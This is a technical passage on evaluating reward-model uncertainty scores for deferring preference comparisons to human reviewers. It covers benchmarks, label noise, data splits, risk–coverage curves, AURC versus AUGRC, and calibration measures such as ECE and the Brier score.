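*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In 100 of the chat comparisons, the preferred answer is from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected one is from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. A reward model can get these right by recognising the stronger model's style. The top-ranked open reward model in the original paper got 96.9% of all 358 chat comparisons right, which leaves about 11 errors, too few to distinguish a good uncertainty ranking from a lucky one.

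In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) removed most of that shortcut by using GPT-4o for both responses. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors into good answers, and annotators confirmed the errors. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed the automatic check and one that failed. The exception is harmful requests, where the preferred response is a refusal by GPT-4o and the rejected one comes from an uncensored model.

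RM-Bench presents each response in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In the "hard" ones, the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. The reward model with the best average was right on 89% of the easy comparisons and 47% of the hard ones, so the benchmark is a good place to look for confident errors.

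Some of its labels for concise responses may be wrong, though. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed plain-text ones, and in chat this cut the average rejected response from 406 tokens to 40. If a summary left out the false claim, the response labelled as wrong is no longer wrong. Reading a sample of these comparisons before using them would help catch this problem.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased conversations between people and AI models. They made the labels differently in each domain:

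- **Factuality:** two language models judged each answer, and the researchers kept only the cases where the two agreed.
- **Precise instructions:** a program checked constraints such as avoiding the letter "u".
- **Mathematics:** the majority answer among many samples served as the reference, and the researchers then checked every example by hand.
- **Safety:** GPT-4o applied written rubrics, followed by manual checks.
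- **Focus:** the wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt, so the label follows from how the researchers made them.
- **Ties:** the researchers wrote questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

The factuality filter removed around 30% of the examples. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also removes cases where two strong judges disagree, which are often the ones a deferral system should catch. Mistakes that both judges make survive the filter. The ties domain is useful because two correct answers form a known tie, so an evaluator can check how much of the review budget an uncertainty score would assign to such pairs.

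Accuracy on RewardBench 2 isn't comparable with accuracy on single comparisons, because the reward model must score the right response above all three wrong ones. A model with a 90% chance of getting each comparison right, independently of the others, would get only 73% of the prompts right. For a deferral test, the evaluator should split each prompt into its three comparisons.

### Why fixed responses can mislead

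These benchmarks use fixed sets of responses, so they become less representative as policies change. Even RewardBench 2 draws on models from 2024 or earlier. A policy trained in 2026 will make different mistakes, and probably fewer obvious ones.

Deliberate mistakes are also easier to spot than natural ones. Malik and colleagues built versions of their factuality set with different kinds of wrong answers, and reward models did worst on the version where every wrong answer was a model's own unprompted mistake. A policy's mistakes are usually unprompted too, so a test built on inserted errors may overstate how well both the reward model and its uncertainty score work.

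A response's score can also depend on which model wrote it. Malik and colleagues compared how reward models ranked answers from eight language models and found that each tended to favour answers from the model it was built on, or from that model's family. This bias will affect a benchmark that pairs responses from different models, but much of it should cancel when both responses come from one policy, because both should benefit from it.

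Rewards can also bunch together on a policy's own responses. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge had high accuracy on a fixed bank of responses. After 800 steps of policy training, the judge gave nearly constant rewards within each of eight sampled groups of four responses. Eight groups is a small sample, but with margins that narrow, a cut-off chosen on the fixed bank could send almost every comparison to the reviewer.

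### Where the labels come from

Every result also depends on what counts as the right answer. A single human label is the simplest choice, but it is noisy. Lambert and colleagues report that disagreement among annotators limits accuracy on some older preference test sets to 60–70%.

Suppose the reward model picks the better response in 95% of the cases it decides itself, and 20% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The model's choice then differs from the label in 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 23% of these cases, so the evaluator would record a selective risk of 23% when the true figure is 5%.

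Label noise also shrinks the measured benefit of review. When the reward model and the reviewer disagree, exactly one of them is right, so a wrong label makes a correction look like a mistake. If a share η of labels is wrong, the measured gain from review is (1 − 2η) times the true gain. In the first section's example, a reviewer removed 25 errors from 100 deferred comparisons, which saved 250 for a review cost of 100. With 35% of labels wrong, the measured reduction would be only 7.5 errors, a saving of 75, so deferring would appear to lose money. Noise is probably worst on close comparisons, which are also the most likely to be deferred.

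A true tie is the extreme case. If annotators must choose, they pick at random, and η is 50%. If 40 ties are deferred, about 20 labels will agree with the reward model, and those deferrals will look unnecessary. If the reward model decides them itself, about 20 will count as errors, although neither response was worse. The best solution is to let annotators mark ties and leave these out of the error count. Deferred ties should still count towards the number of reviews, since a score is poor if all the reviews it triggers are ties. The evaluator also needs a rule for when a reviewer declares a tie, as the judge used by Xu and colleagues can.

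Repeated labels reduce the noise and show where annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer one response, a single label favors the other 20% of the time, but a majority of five labels does so only 6% of the time. In the example above, the recorded selective risk would fall from 23% to about 10%. Five labels are still too few to identify ties reliably, because evenly divided annotators would split 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5% of cases. If the budget covers relabeling only some cases, they should be chosen at random. Rechecking only the apparent errors would correct the cases wrongly recorded as errors but miss those wrongly recorded as successes.

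Verifiable answers avoid disagreement between people because unit tests and known solutions give the same verdict every time. They aren't perfect, and Malik and colleagues checked their mathematics examples by hand partly because automatic matching mishandled differences in rounding and units. A bigger limitation is that these labels cover only correctness, and a reward model that ranks its errors well on algebra may not do so on tactful advice.

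A gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for human preference, can label as many policy responses as the evaluator wants. It is therefore the practical choice for optimised responses, where human labels would soon be out of date. But if it shares a mistake with the reward model under test, that mistake is scored as correct. Using two gold models, as *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* does, helps only to the extent that their errors differ. A few hundred human labels on the same responses would show how much to trust the gold models.

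The correct answers must not come from the reviewer. If the same language model judges the deferred cases and supplies the correct answers, its measured error rate on those cases will be zero, and deferring more will always seem to help.

### Three splits

Besides the reward model's training data, the evaluator needs three separate sets of comparisons: one to fit the uncertainty score, one to set the threshold, and one to report the result.

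Suppose the target is a selective risk of 5% and a cut-off's true risk is 6%. With 400 accepted comparisons, its measured risk will be 5% or less about 23% of the time. An evaluator who tries ten cut-offs and keeps the one with the highest coverage that meets the target is likely to pick one that met it by chance. Measuring the chosen cut-off's risk on fresh data removes this bias.

The fitting and threshold sets should normally come from in-distribution data, with the shifted sets used only for reporting results. If the evaluator tunes the uncertainty score on RM-Bench's styles, those styles no longer test how the score performs on unfamiliar shifts.

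All versions of a prompt must go into the same split. This applies to RM-Bench's nine comparisons per prompt and to RewardBench's 984 code comparisons, which use the same 164 problems in six programming languages. A random split would put nearly every one of those problems on both sides. Setting the threshold on one benchmark and reporting on the other doesn't prevent overlap, because RewardBench and RM-Bench both take prompts from AlpacaEval, XSTest and HumanEvalPack. The safest method is to group comparisons by their underlying prompt across all sources before splitting.

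### How many comparisons are enough

For a selective risk of 5% measured on 400 accepted comparisons, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.021,

or about 2 percentage points either way. The true risk could plausibly be 3% or 7%. At 80% coverage, getting 400 accepted comparisons takes 500 in total, and halving the margin takes four times as many.

Safety subsets are often much smaller. RewardBench has 100 comparisons each for refusing dangerous requests and refusing offensive ones. At 80% coverage, each subset leaves 80 accepted comparisons, so a 5% risk means four errors. The simple formula is unreliable with so few errors, and an exact binomial interval runs from about 1% to 12%. That is too wide to distinguish a system that meets a 5% target from one that makes twice as many errors.

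Several comparisons built from the same prompt add less information than the same number of independent comparisons. RM-Bench has 157 prompts that look alarming but are harmless, with nine comparisons each, for a total of 1,413. If errors on the same prompt have an average correlation of 0.5, these carry about as much information as 1,413 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 283 independent comparisons. A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts, with all their comparisons, accounts for the correlation without the evaluator having to guess its size.

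## Drawing the risk–coverage curve and summarising it

A review budget limits how many comparisons a system can defer, but the people testing an uncertainty score often don't know that budget, and it may change later. They don't have to guess it, because the risk–coverage curve gives the error rate among undeferred comparisons at every possible coverage. The curve can be summarised by a single number in several ways, and which of two scores looks better can depend on the summary used.

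### From a ranking to a curve

For each test comparison, the evaluator needs the label, the reward model's verdict and the uncertainty score. A verdict is correct, in the definition *RewardUQ* uses, if the preferred response gets the higher reward. The procedure is:

1. Sort the N comparisons from surest to least sure.
2. Accept the first k, as if the reward model decided them itself.
3. Compute the coverage, k/N, and the selective risk, which is the number of errors among those k divided by k.
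4. Repeat for every k from 1 to N and plot selective risk against coverage.

At 100% coverage, the risk equals the reward model's overall error rate, whichever score is used. If a score carries no information about errors, the curve is flat at that rate on average. The curve for a score that ranks every error last stays at zero until all the correct verdicts are included, then climbs. The curve depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score leaves it unchanged.

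Drawing the curve requires a rule for ordering comparisons with tied scores. The 16-vote judge described earlier may give hundreds of comparisons the same score, and sorting software may leave them in file order. If the file lists easy comparisons first, the curve will look better than it should. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests image classifiers, uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. If a group of four tied comparisons contains one error, each of its four positions then contributes a quarter of an error.

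Some systems, such as a judge trained to abstain, have a single coverage and selective risk, which give one point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares such a system with a score-based one by moving the score's threshold until the two coverages match, then comparing the risks. The same method works for the confidence intervals in *RewardUQ*, where a verdict counts as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. If 60% of verdicts are confident, the fair comparison is with the plain margin at 60% coverage.

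### Ten comparisons, two scores

Suppose a reward model gets three of ten comparisons wrong, and two uncertainty scores, B and C, each rank the ten verdicts from most to least certain. B puts the errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, while C puts them at ranks 4, 5 and 6.

| Coverage | Errors accepted, B | Selective risk, B | Errors accepted, C | Selective risk, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
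| 20% | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 | 20% | 2 | 40% |
| 60% | 1 | 17% | 3 | 50% |
| 70% | 1 | 14% | 3 | 43% |
| 80% | 1 | 12.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 2 | 22% | 3 | 33% |
| 100% | 3 | 30% | 3 | 30% |

C is better up to 30% coverage, where it accepts no errors. The scores tie at 40%, and B is better from 50% to 90%. If the reviewer can check two comparisons, using B to choose them catches two errors and leaves one among the other eight, while using C picks two correct verdicts and leaves all three errors.

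### The summary numbers

The area under the risk–coverage curve, AURC, is the average of the selective risks:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R_k is the selective risk when the system accepts k comparisons. Lower is better. B has an AURC of 0.324 and C has 0.259, so AURC prefers C. Franc and colleagues interpret AURC as the selective risk to expect if someone picked the coverage uniformly at random. Hardly any operator would choose a coverage that way.

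Excess AURC is a score's AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same verdicts. Here, a perfect ranking would put the errors at ranks 8, 9 and 10 and have an AURC of 0.065, so the excess is 0.259 for B and 0.194 for C. Subtracting the same amount from both doesn't change their order.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for errors measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct verdict, with ties counting as half. Three errors and seven correct verdicts make 21 pairs. B orders 14 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.67, and C orders nine correctly, for 0.43. A random ranking averages 0.5, so C does worse than chance.

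Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC) in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. Generalized risk divides the number of accepted errors by all N comparisons instead of by the k accepted ones. The accepted errors in the table sum to 13 for B and 18 for C, and dividing by 10 × 10 gives AUGRCs of 0.13 and 0.18. Across the ten coverages, an average of 1.3 errors go unreviewed with B and 1.8 with C, so B is better by this measure.

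AUGRC also has an exact relation to accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

To see why, we can draw two comparisons at random, using the first to set the threshold and the second to test. AUGRC is the probability that the second verdict is wrong and has higher confidence than the first. The first verdict is correct and the second wrong with probability acc · (1 − acc), and in that case the second has higher confidence with probability 1 − AUROC. Both are wrong with probability (1 − acc)², and in that case the second has higher confidence half the time.

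For B and C, the formula gives 0.115 and 0.165, each 0.015 below the discrete sum. The gap equals (1 − acc)/(2N) and arises because the discrete sum also counts each error once at its own threshold. With 1,000 comparisons and the same accuracy, the gap would be 0.00015.

| Measure | Score B | Score C | Random order, on average | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.259 | 0.300 | 0.065 |
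| Excess AURC | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.235 | 0 |
| AUROC for errors | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 1 |
| AUGRC | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.165 | 0.06 |

On AURC, C beats a random order and B loses to one. On AUROC and AUGRC, it is the other way round.

### Why the two areas disagree

An error at rank t stays in the accepted set for every k from t to N. In AURC, it adds 1/k each time, so its total contribution is

(1/N) · (1/t + 1/(t + 1) + … + 1/N).

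In AUGRC, an error at rank t adds 1/N to the risk at each coverage level from t/N upward, which averages to (N − t + 1)/N² over all N levels. With ten comparisons, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to AURC and one at rank 10 adds 0.01, a ratio of 29 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in AUGRC. B's error at rank 1 accounts for 90% of its AURC.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, worked out what these weights become with unlimited data. An error's weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases in which the model is less confident, and the weights average 1 over all cases. An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6. The weight has no upper limit, whereas the corresponding weight for AUGRC, 2G, never exceeds 2. On this scale, AURC gives an error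 more weight than AUGRC does only when the error falls in roughly the most confident fifth of cases.

The better measure of safety therefore depends on what share of cases the operator can defer. An operator who can't tolerate a single error could use C and defer 70% of cases. B wouldn't meet that requirement unless every case were reviewed, because its error is at rank 1. But if reviewers can check at most 30% of cases, C's lack of errors at low coverage is irrelevant. At 70% and 80% coverage, C lets through three times as many errors as B.

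In this example, the two measures rank B and C the same way when averaged over only the coverages that matter. Over coverages from 70% to 100%, B has the lower average selective risk (0.198, versus 0.359 for C) and the lower average generalized risk (0.175, versus 0.30). Over coverages up to 30%, C is lower on both because it makes no errors there.

### The case against AURC

Traub and colleagues argue that selective risk is suitable for evaluating a system at a chosen threshold but should not be averaged over thresholds. At a fixed threshold, a person whose case the system accepted wants to know the chance that the verdict is wrong, which is what selective risk measures. Someone comparing scores before choosing a threshold cares about all cases, including those the system would defer.

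They also require a summary to improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. AUGRC always meets this requirement, because its formula falls as either one rises, but AURC fails it for B and C, which have equal accuracy. Traub and colleagues constructed a worse failure with 20 predictions, where the system with both lower accuracy and lower AUROC had the better AURC.

The same thing happened on real data when Traub and colleagues compared two systems on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs. One used DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the classifier a learned option to hold back, and the other used Monte Carlo dropout. The DeepGamblers system was more accurate and ranked its errors better, yet the dropout system had the better AURC. The four most confident of the DeepGamblers system's 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its curve, up to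 about 27% coverage. Traub and colleagues found that the images behind both systems' most confident errors were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" ranks 13 confidence scores on six image datasets to test how often the choice of measure matters. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. Each measure's ranking was stable across 500 bootstrap samples, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score moved from eighth place to third. The paper doesn't test reward models, but the argument about weights doesn't depend on images.

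Label errors are a bigger concern for preference data than for photographs. With 20% of labels wrong at random, as in the earlier example, the difference between two scores' AURCs shrinks by 40% on average, but the same score still has the lower AURC on average. In any one test set, however, which comparisons are mislabelled depends on chance. With 1,000 comparisons, one false error at rank 1 adds 0.0075 to AURC, about 11 times as much as one at the median rank. For AUGRC, a false error at rank 1 adds only twice as much as one at the median.

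A good precaution is to relabel roughly the most certain 5% of comparisons under each score, including those the reward model seemed to get right.

### The case for keeping it

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considers AUGRC but chooses excess AURC as its main measure. It studies detectors that pass the Android apps they classify with the lowest confidence to human analysts. If a detector labels a malicious app harmless with high confidence, no analyst sees it, and rejecting more low-confidence predictions doesn't help. AURC penalises these errors most. AUROC may not reflect them, because two confidence scores with equal AUROC may have very different numbers of errors among the most confident predictions.

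In that study the choice made little difference, since the rankings by AUGRC and excess AURC had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean identical orders). The image and malware results therefore differ on how often the choice matters in practice. Both studies compare a limited set of methods, so neither figure is a good guide to how much the choice will matter for reward-model scores.

Training a policy against the reward model provides a further argument for AURC, which gives confident errors a large weight. A policy that discovers such an error can repeatedly produce the same kind of response. However, an AURC computed on ordinary comparisons would then understate how often the error occurs in use, which is a reason to look for confident errors directly, especially among optimised responses, rather than rely on one large term in an average.

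Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, object that AURC puts extreme weight on high-confidence cases, even though the order of these cases usually means little. For example, reward-model margins of 6.1 and 6.3 both imply a preference probability above 99.7%. Their alternative averages selective risk only over thresholds in the low-confidence region, which gives every case above that region the same weight. They designed it as a training loss, but for evaluation it means averaging over the higher coverages, as in the 70–100% calculation above. Traub and colleagues likewise suggest a partial AUGRC when some coverages are known to be irrelevant.

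AUGRC is the better default for comparing uncertainty scores when no target coverage has been chosen, because a few doubtful labels can't dominate it. It should be reported with a count of the errors in the 10% of comparisons with the lowest uncertainty, and someone should read those errors. If even one of them would be unacceptable, that count matters more than either AURC or AUGRC.

### When some errors cost more

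All these numbers weight every error equally. Suppose B's error at rank 1 was to prefer the duller of two birthday messages, and its error at rank 10 was to prefer code that deletes a user's files. If the two errors swapped places, the dangerous one would go unreviewed at every coverage, but the curve and all four summary numbers would stay the same. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that no summary computed from the risk–coverage curve alone can detect such a difference, and that AURC and a measure that accounts for how bad each error is can rank two systems in opposite orders.

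Adding up losses instead of counting errors fixes this. If the file deletion has a loss of 100 and the other two errors have a loss of 1 each, the loss-weighted AUGRC is 1.12 for B's original order and 10.03 after the swap. Traub and colleagues designed AUGRC to work with any measure of loss, but the formula involving AUROC holds only when every error has the same loss.

When costs are hard to state, reporting selective risk separately for the critical cases serves a similar purpose. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) does this for a medical grading task in which about 70% of the test cases have the lowest grade and so dominate overall accuracy. Common cases could also dominate a reward model's overall risk. If the model decides 1,000 comparisons and makes 20 errors, its selective risk is 2%, but if ten of those errors fall among the 50 comparisons about dangerous requests, the risk for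 those 50 is 20%.

### Accuracy can hide a poor ranking

A more accurate reward model can win on AURC with a much worse uncertainty score. With many comparisons and an overall error rate e, a perfect ranking has an AURC of

e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e).

A reward model that is wrong 30% of the time has an area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) of 0.050 if its uncertainty score orders its cases perfectly. A reward model that is wrong 4% of the time and orders its cases at random has a lower, and therefore better, AURC of 0.040, even though its uncertainty score is useless. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies selective prediction to identifying molecules, makes the same point and reports a relative AURC alongside the plain one.

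Excess AURC, which subtracts the perfect ranking's AURC, still depends on the error rate e. A random order has an excess AURC of −(1 − e) · ln(1 − e), which is 0.25 at a 30% error rate and 0.095 at a 10% error rate, even though the order is equally uninformative in both cases.

AUGRC also combines accuracy and ranking, but the formula can separate them. Suppose the ensemble from the earlier example, with 75% accuracy, has an AUROC of 0.68, and the single reward model, with 72% accuracy, has an AUROC of 0.70. The single model ranks its errors slightly better, but the ensemble has the lower AUGRC, 0.091 against 0.100. The single model's AUROC would need to rise to about 0.74 to match the ensemble's AUGRC.

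Preferring the ensemble is reasonable when choosing between complete systems, because it lets fewer errors through on average, but it would be the wrong conclusion when choosing an uncertainty score. So when the two scores can't rank the same verdicts, the evaluator should report accuracy and AUROC separately alongside AUGRC.

### Estimating the areas from a finite test set

Papers compute AURC in slightly different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins neighbouring points with straight lines, measures the area from coverage 1/n to 1 and divides by the width of that range. For B and C, this gives 0.288 and 0.271 instead of 0.324 and 0.259, which shrinks the gap from 0.065 to 0.017. With thousands of comparisons, the versions give nearly the same value, but an evaluator should use one version throughout and avoid comparing values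 between papers that don't state which version they use.

The plain average estimates what AURC would be with unlimited data. Zhou and colleagues show that it is generally biased but converges to the right value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to √(ln n / n). Going from 100 to 10,000 comparisons reduces the error about sevenfold, compared with tenfold for an ordinary average. In their experiments, SELE, an approximation proposed by Franc and colleagues, consistently underestimated AURC, and doubling it tended to overestimate. The plain average takes only one sort and one pass through the data, so there is little reason to use a substitute. Zhou and colleagues leave the behaviour of these estimators under distribution shift to future work.

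The estimated weights are also least precise for the surest cases. Among 1,000 cases, the surest has a weight of 7.5 with a standard error of about 1.3, by Zhou and colleagues' formula for the error in the weights, while a case in the middle has a weight of 0.69 with a standard error of 0.03. A larger sample doesn't make the weight of its surest case more precise, because that case's true rank is just as uncertain relative to the cases beyond it.

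The bootstrap over whole prompts, described earlier, also gives an interval for each area:

1. Draw as many prompts as the test set contains, with replacement, and keep all the comparisons that belong to each.
2. Sort them again and recompute the whole curve and its summaries.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two scores, the evaluator should apply both to the same resamples and compute a confidence interval for the difference. Two separate intervals can overlap even when one score is better in nearly every resample.

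*Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) provides a full example. The model reads a report of a clinical trial and classifies an outcome as increased, decreased or not significantly different. The 1,218 test questions were about 333 articles, so Li resampled whole articles.

| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.0128 | 0.0082 to 0.0182 |
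| Excess AURC | 0.0100 | 0.0064 to 0.0145 |
| AUGRC | 0.0105 | 0.0069 to 0.0147 |

The model was wrong on 7.3% of all questions and on 2.6% of the 80% it was most sure of. Putting its accuracy and AUGRC into the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.88, so the ranking is good. But even with more than 1,200 questions, the upper end of the AURC interval is more than twice the lower end.

Li also found no errors among the 427 most confident answers (35% of the total), but the true error rate there may not be zero. If the answers were independent, a rate of up to 0.7% would still be compatible with 427 correct answers. The real limit is probably higher, because questions about the same article are related and the 35% mark is a convenient point chosen from the finished curve. A bootstrap wouldn't reveal this uncertainty, because it only redraws cases already in the test set, and none of the most confident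 answers there is wrong.

### What to report

The full curve should appear before any summary statistic, with a bootstrap band and the number of errors at low coverage. At 5% coverage of a 1,000-comparison test set, a single error changes the selective risk by two percentage points, so sharp peaks in that region often reflect one or two cases.

Another useful summary is the selective risk at the coverage the review budget allows, which is 80% if reviewers can handle 200 of every 1,000 comparisons. If the budget isn't settled, the risk can be reported at a few fixed coverages. *ShiftGuard* reports 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and Pan and colleagues look at error in the least uncertain half. It also helps to give the share of all errors that fall among the deferred cases. Li's model made 89 errors, and 64 of them were in the least confident 20% of its answers, so a reviewer who checked those answers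 would have seen 72% of the errors. These figures don't show whether the reviewer would have corrected the errors, or whether a threshold chosen on this curve will keep its error rate on new data.

Each shift needs its own curve, because pooling can make a useless score look good. Suppose the reward model gets 10 of 100 familiar comparisons wrong and 40 of 100 optimised ones, and the test set combines the two. An uncertainty score that gives every familiar comparison the value 1 and every optimised one the value 2 has a pooled AUROC of 0.70. Within each set, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. If the policy had instead learned to produce responses that look unusually certain, reversing the values, the pooled AUROC would be 0.30.

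The malware study ranks each month's apps separately for this kind of reason. Pooling results from several versions of a model creates a related problem in the Pap smear study. It adjusted each version's confidence separately, so confidence values weren't comparable across versions, and the AURC of the pooled predictions could differ appreciably from the average of the separate AURCs.

A score chosen on familiar data can also be the wrong one for shifted data. In Traub and colleagues' tests on CAMELYON-17, a set of tissue images, a system that combined DeepGamblers training with Monte Carlo dropout had a better AUGRC on familiar images (0.003) than an ordinary classifier's top-class probability (0.008). On shifted images, the combined system's AUGRC rose to 0.149, the worst of the 13 compared, while the ordinary classifier's rose to 0.091. AUGRC alone doesn't separate the effect of lost accuracy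 from that of worse ranking, so AUROC and accuracy also belong next to each shift's curve.

A pooled curve is still worth drawing if its mix of cases matches the mix in real use, because one threshold will then apply to all of them. The mix should come from usage records where possible. In the example above, the evaluator set it by including 100 comparisons of each kind.

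## Measuring calibration and seeing what it leaves out

Two reward models that rank their verdicts the same way have identical risk–coverage curves, even if one assigns a 1% chance of error where the other assigns 10%. But the cost rule from the first section depends on the probability itself. At the prices used there (10 for an error, 1 for a perfect review), its 10% threshold works only if verdicts given a 10% chance of error are wrong about 10% of the time. Calibration is this match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

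### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), the evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins by confidence. For a comparison, the confidence is the preference probability of the response that the reward model picked, so it never falls below 50%. Each bin has an average confidence and an accuracy, and the ECE is the average gap between them, weighted by the number of cases:

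ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |conf_b − acc_b|.

Suppose 100 comparisons fall into three bins.

| Average confidence | Comparisons | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0.05 |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.06, which looks small. Under the cost rule, the operator accepts verdicts with more than 90% confidence, which here are the 30 in the last row. The operator expects 1.5 errors among them but gets six. Those errors cost 60, whereas reviewing all 30 comparisons would have cost 30. For deferral, the gap near and above the threshold matters more than the average gap. Its direction also matters, and the ECE doesn't measure that.

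A preference probability depends on which response comes first. If the first response has a 95% chance of winning, the second has a 5% chance. *RewardUQ* therefore enters each comparison twice, once in each order, with the label reversed the second time. The 30 comparisons in the last row then fill two bins. One has an average prediction of 95% and a win rate of 80%, the other has 5% and 20%, and the gap is 0.15 in both. If the bins are symmetric around 50%, the total is the same as when binning by confidence.

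Calibration measurements go wrong when the file always lists the preferred response in the same position and the evaluator bins the probabilities in that order only. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses data in which the preferred item always comes second and every label is 1, and its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. Suppose a reward model is always 72% confident and is right 72% of the time. It assigns the preferred response a probability of 0.72 in 72 of 100 comparisons and 0.28 in the other 28. Since every label is 1, the gaps between probability and label are 0.28 and 0.72, and the ECE is 0.40 even though the model is perfectly calibrated.

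The sigmoid of a single response's reward isn't the probability that the response is good, because Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the absolute level of the rewards. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that these sigmoid values from a Skywork reward model averaged 0.90 on a set of answers, 47% of which were correct, giving an ECE of 0.455. Much of that error may come from the arbitrary reward level.

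### How the bins change the answer

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and both wide and narrow bins cause problems. Suppose a model gives half its verdicts at 62% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half at 68% confidence and gets 60% right. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 65%, so the gap is zero. Splitting that bin at 65% gives two bins, each with a gap of 0.08. The wide bin also hides that the model is less accurate when it is more confident.

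Narrow bins contain few cases, so chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average gap in a bin of n cases with accuracy a is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/n). If 500 comparisons have confidences spread evenly between 50% and 100%, a perfectly calibrated model will have a measured ECE of about 0.03 with five bins, 0.04 with ten and 0.10 with fifty. Entering each comparison in both orders doubles the rows but adds no information, so it doesn't reduce the noise.

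An evaluator can check how much of a measured ECE is noise by drawing new labels at random from the model's stated probabilities, recomputing the ECE, and repeating this about 1,000 times. If the measured ECE falls inside the resulting range, the data are compatible with perfect calibration.

Calibration error also depends on how the bins are weighted. The average calibration error (ACE) gives every bin the same weight, however few cases it has. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) reports both ECE and ACE for a model that scores partial solutions to mathematical problems. On competition problems attempted by Llama-3.1-8B, the recalibrated scores had an ECE of 0.078 and an ACE of 0.399. Most cases were in bins with small gaps, but some bins with few cases had large gaps. If those are the high-confidence bins, the ACE is the more useful warning.

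### The Brier score

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (p − y)² over the comparisons, where p is the predicted probability that the first response wins and y is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Swapping the responses changes p to 1 − p and y to 1 − y, which leaves the square the same, so each comparison needs to be scored in only one order.

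Among verdicts with the same confidence c and accuracy a, the average squared error is

(c − a)² + a(1 − a).

The squared gap measures miscalibration, and the other term measures the remaining uncertainty about which verdicts in the group are right. This second term is small only when nearly all the verdicts are right or nearly all are wrong. In the example with three bins, the Brier score is 0.2175. A model with the same 67% accuracy that gave every verdict 67% confidence would have an ECE of zero but a slightly worse Brier score of 0.221.

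*Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports the ECE but bases its comparisons on the Brier score and the log-loss, because a model that always predicts the average success rate has an ECE of zero. However, the Brier score combines calibration with how well the predictions separate successes from failures, so a bad score could come from either. Park and colleagues also point out that even a perfectly calibrated model won't usually score zero, so no fixed value marks success.

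### Two reward models with 72% accuracy

Suppose two reward models each get 72 of 100 comparisons right. The constant model is always 72% confident. The overconfident model is 99% confident when it is right and 95% confident when it is wrong.

| | Constant model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 72% | 97.9% |
| ECE, ten equal bins | 0 | 0.26 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
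| AUROC for errors | 0.50 | 1 |
| Selective risk after deferring the least sure 28% | 28% on average | 0% |

The constant model scores better on both calibration measures, but it gives every verdict the same confidence, so deferring 28 verdicts means picking them at random. The overconfident model ranks every correct verdict above every wrong one by confidence, so its area under the risk–coverage curve is as low as 72% accuracy allows.

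Applying the cost rule shows what each model lacks. The constant model assigns a 28% chance of error to every verdict, so the system defers all 100 comparisons at a cost of 100. Given only that estimate, this is the right decision, because acting on every verdict would cost 280. The overconfident model assigns a 1% or 5% chance of error, both below the 10% threshold, so the system defers nothing and makes 28 errors, at a cost of 280. If labelled data showed that verdicts below 97% confidence were unreliable, the operator could move the cut-off there, and the cost would fall to 28, all of it from reviews.

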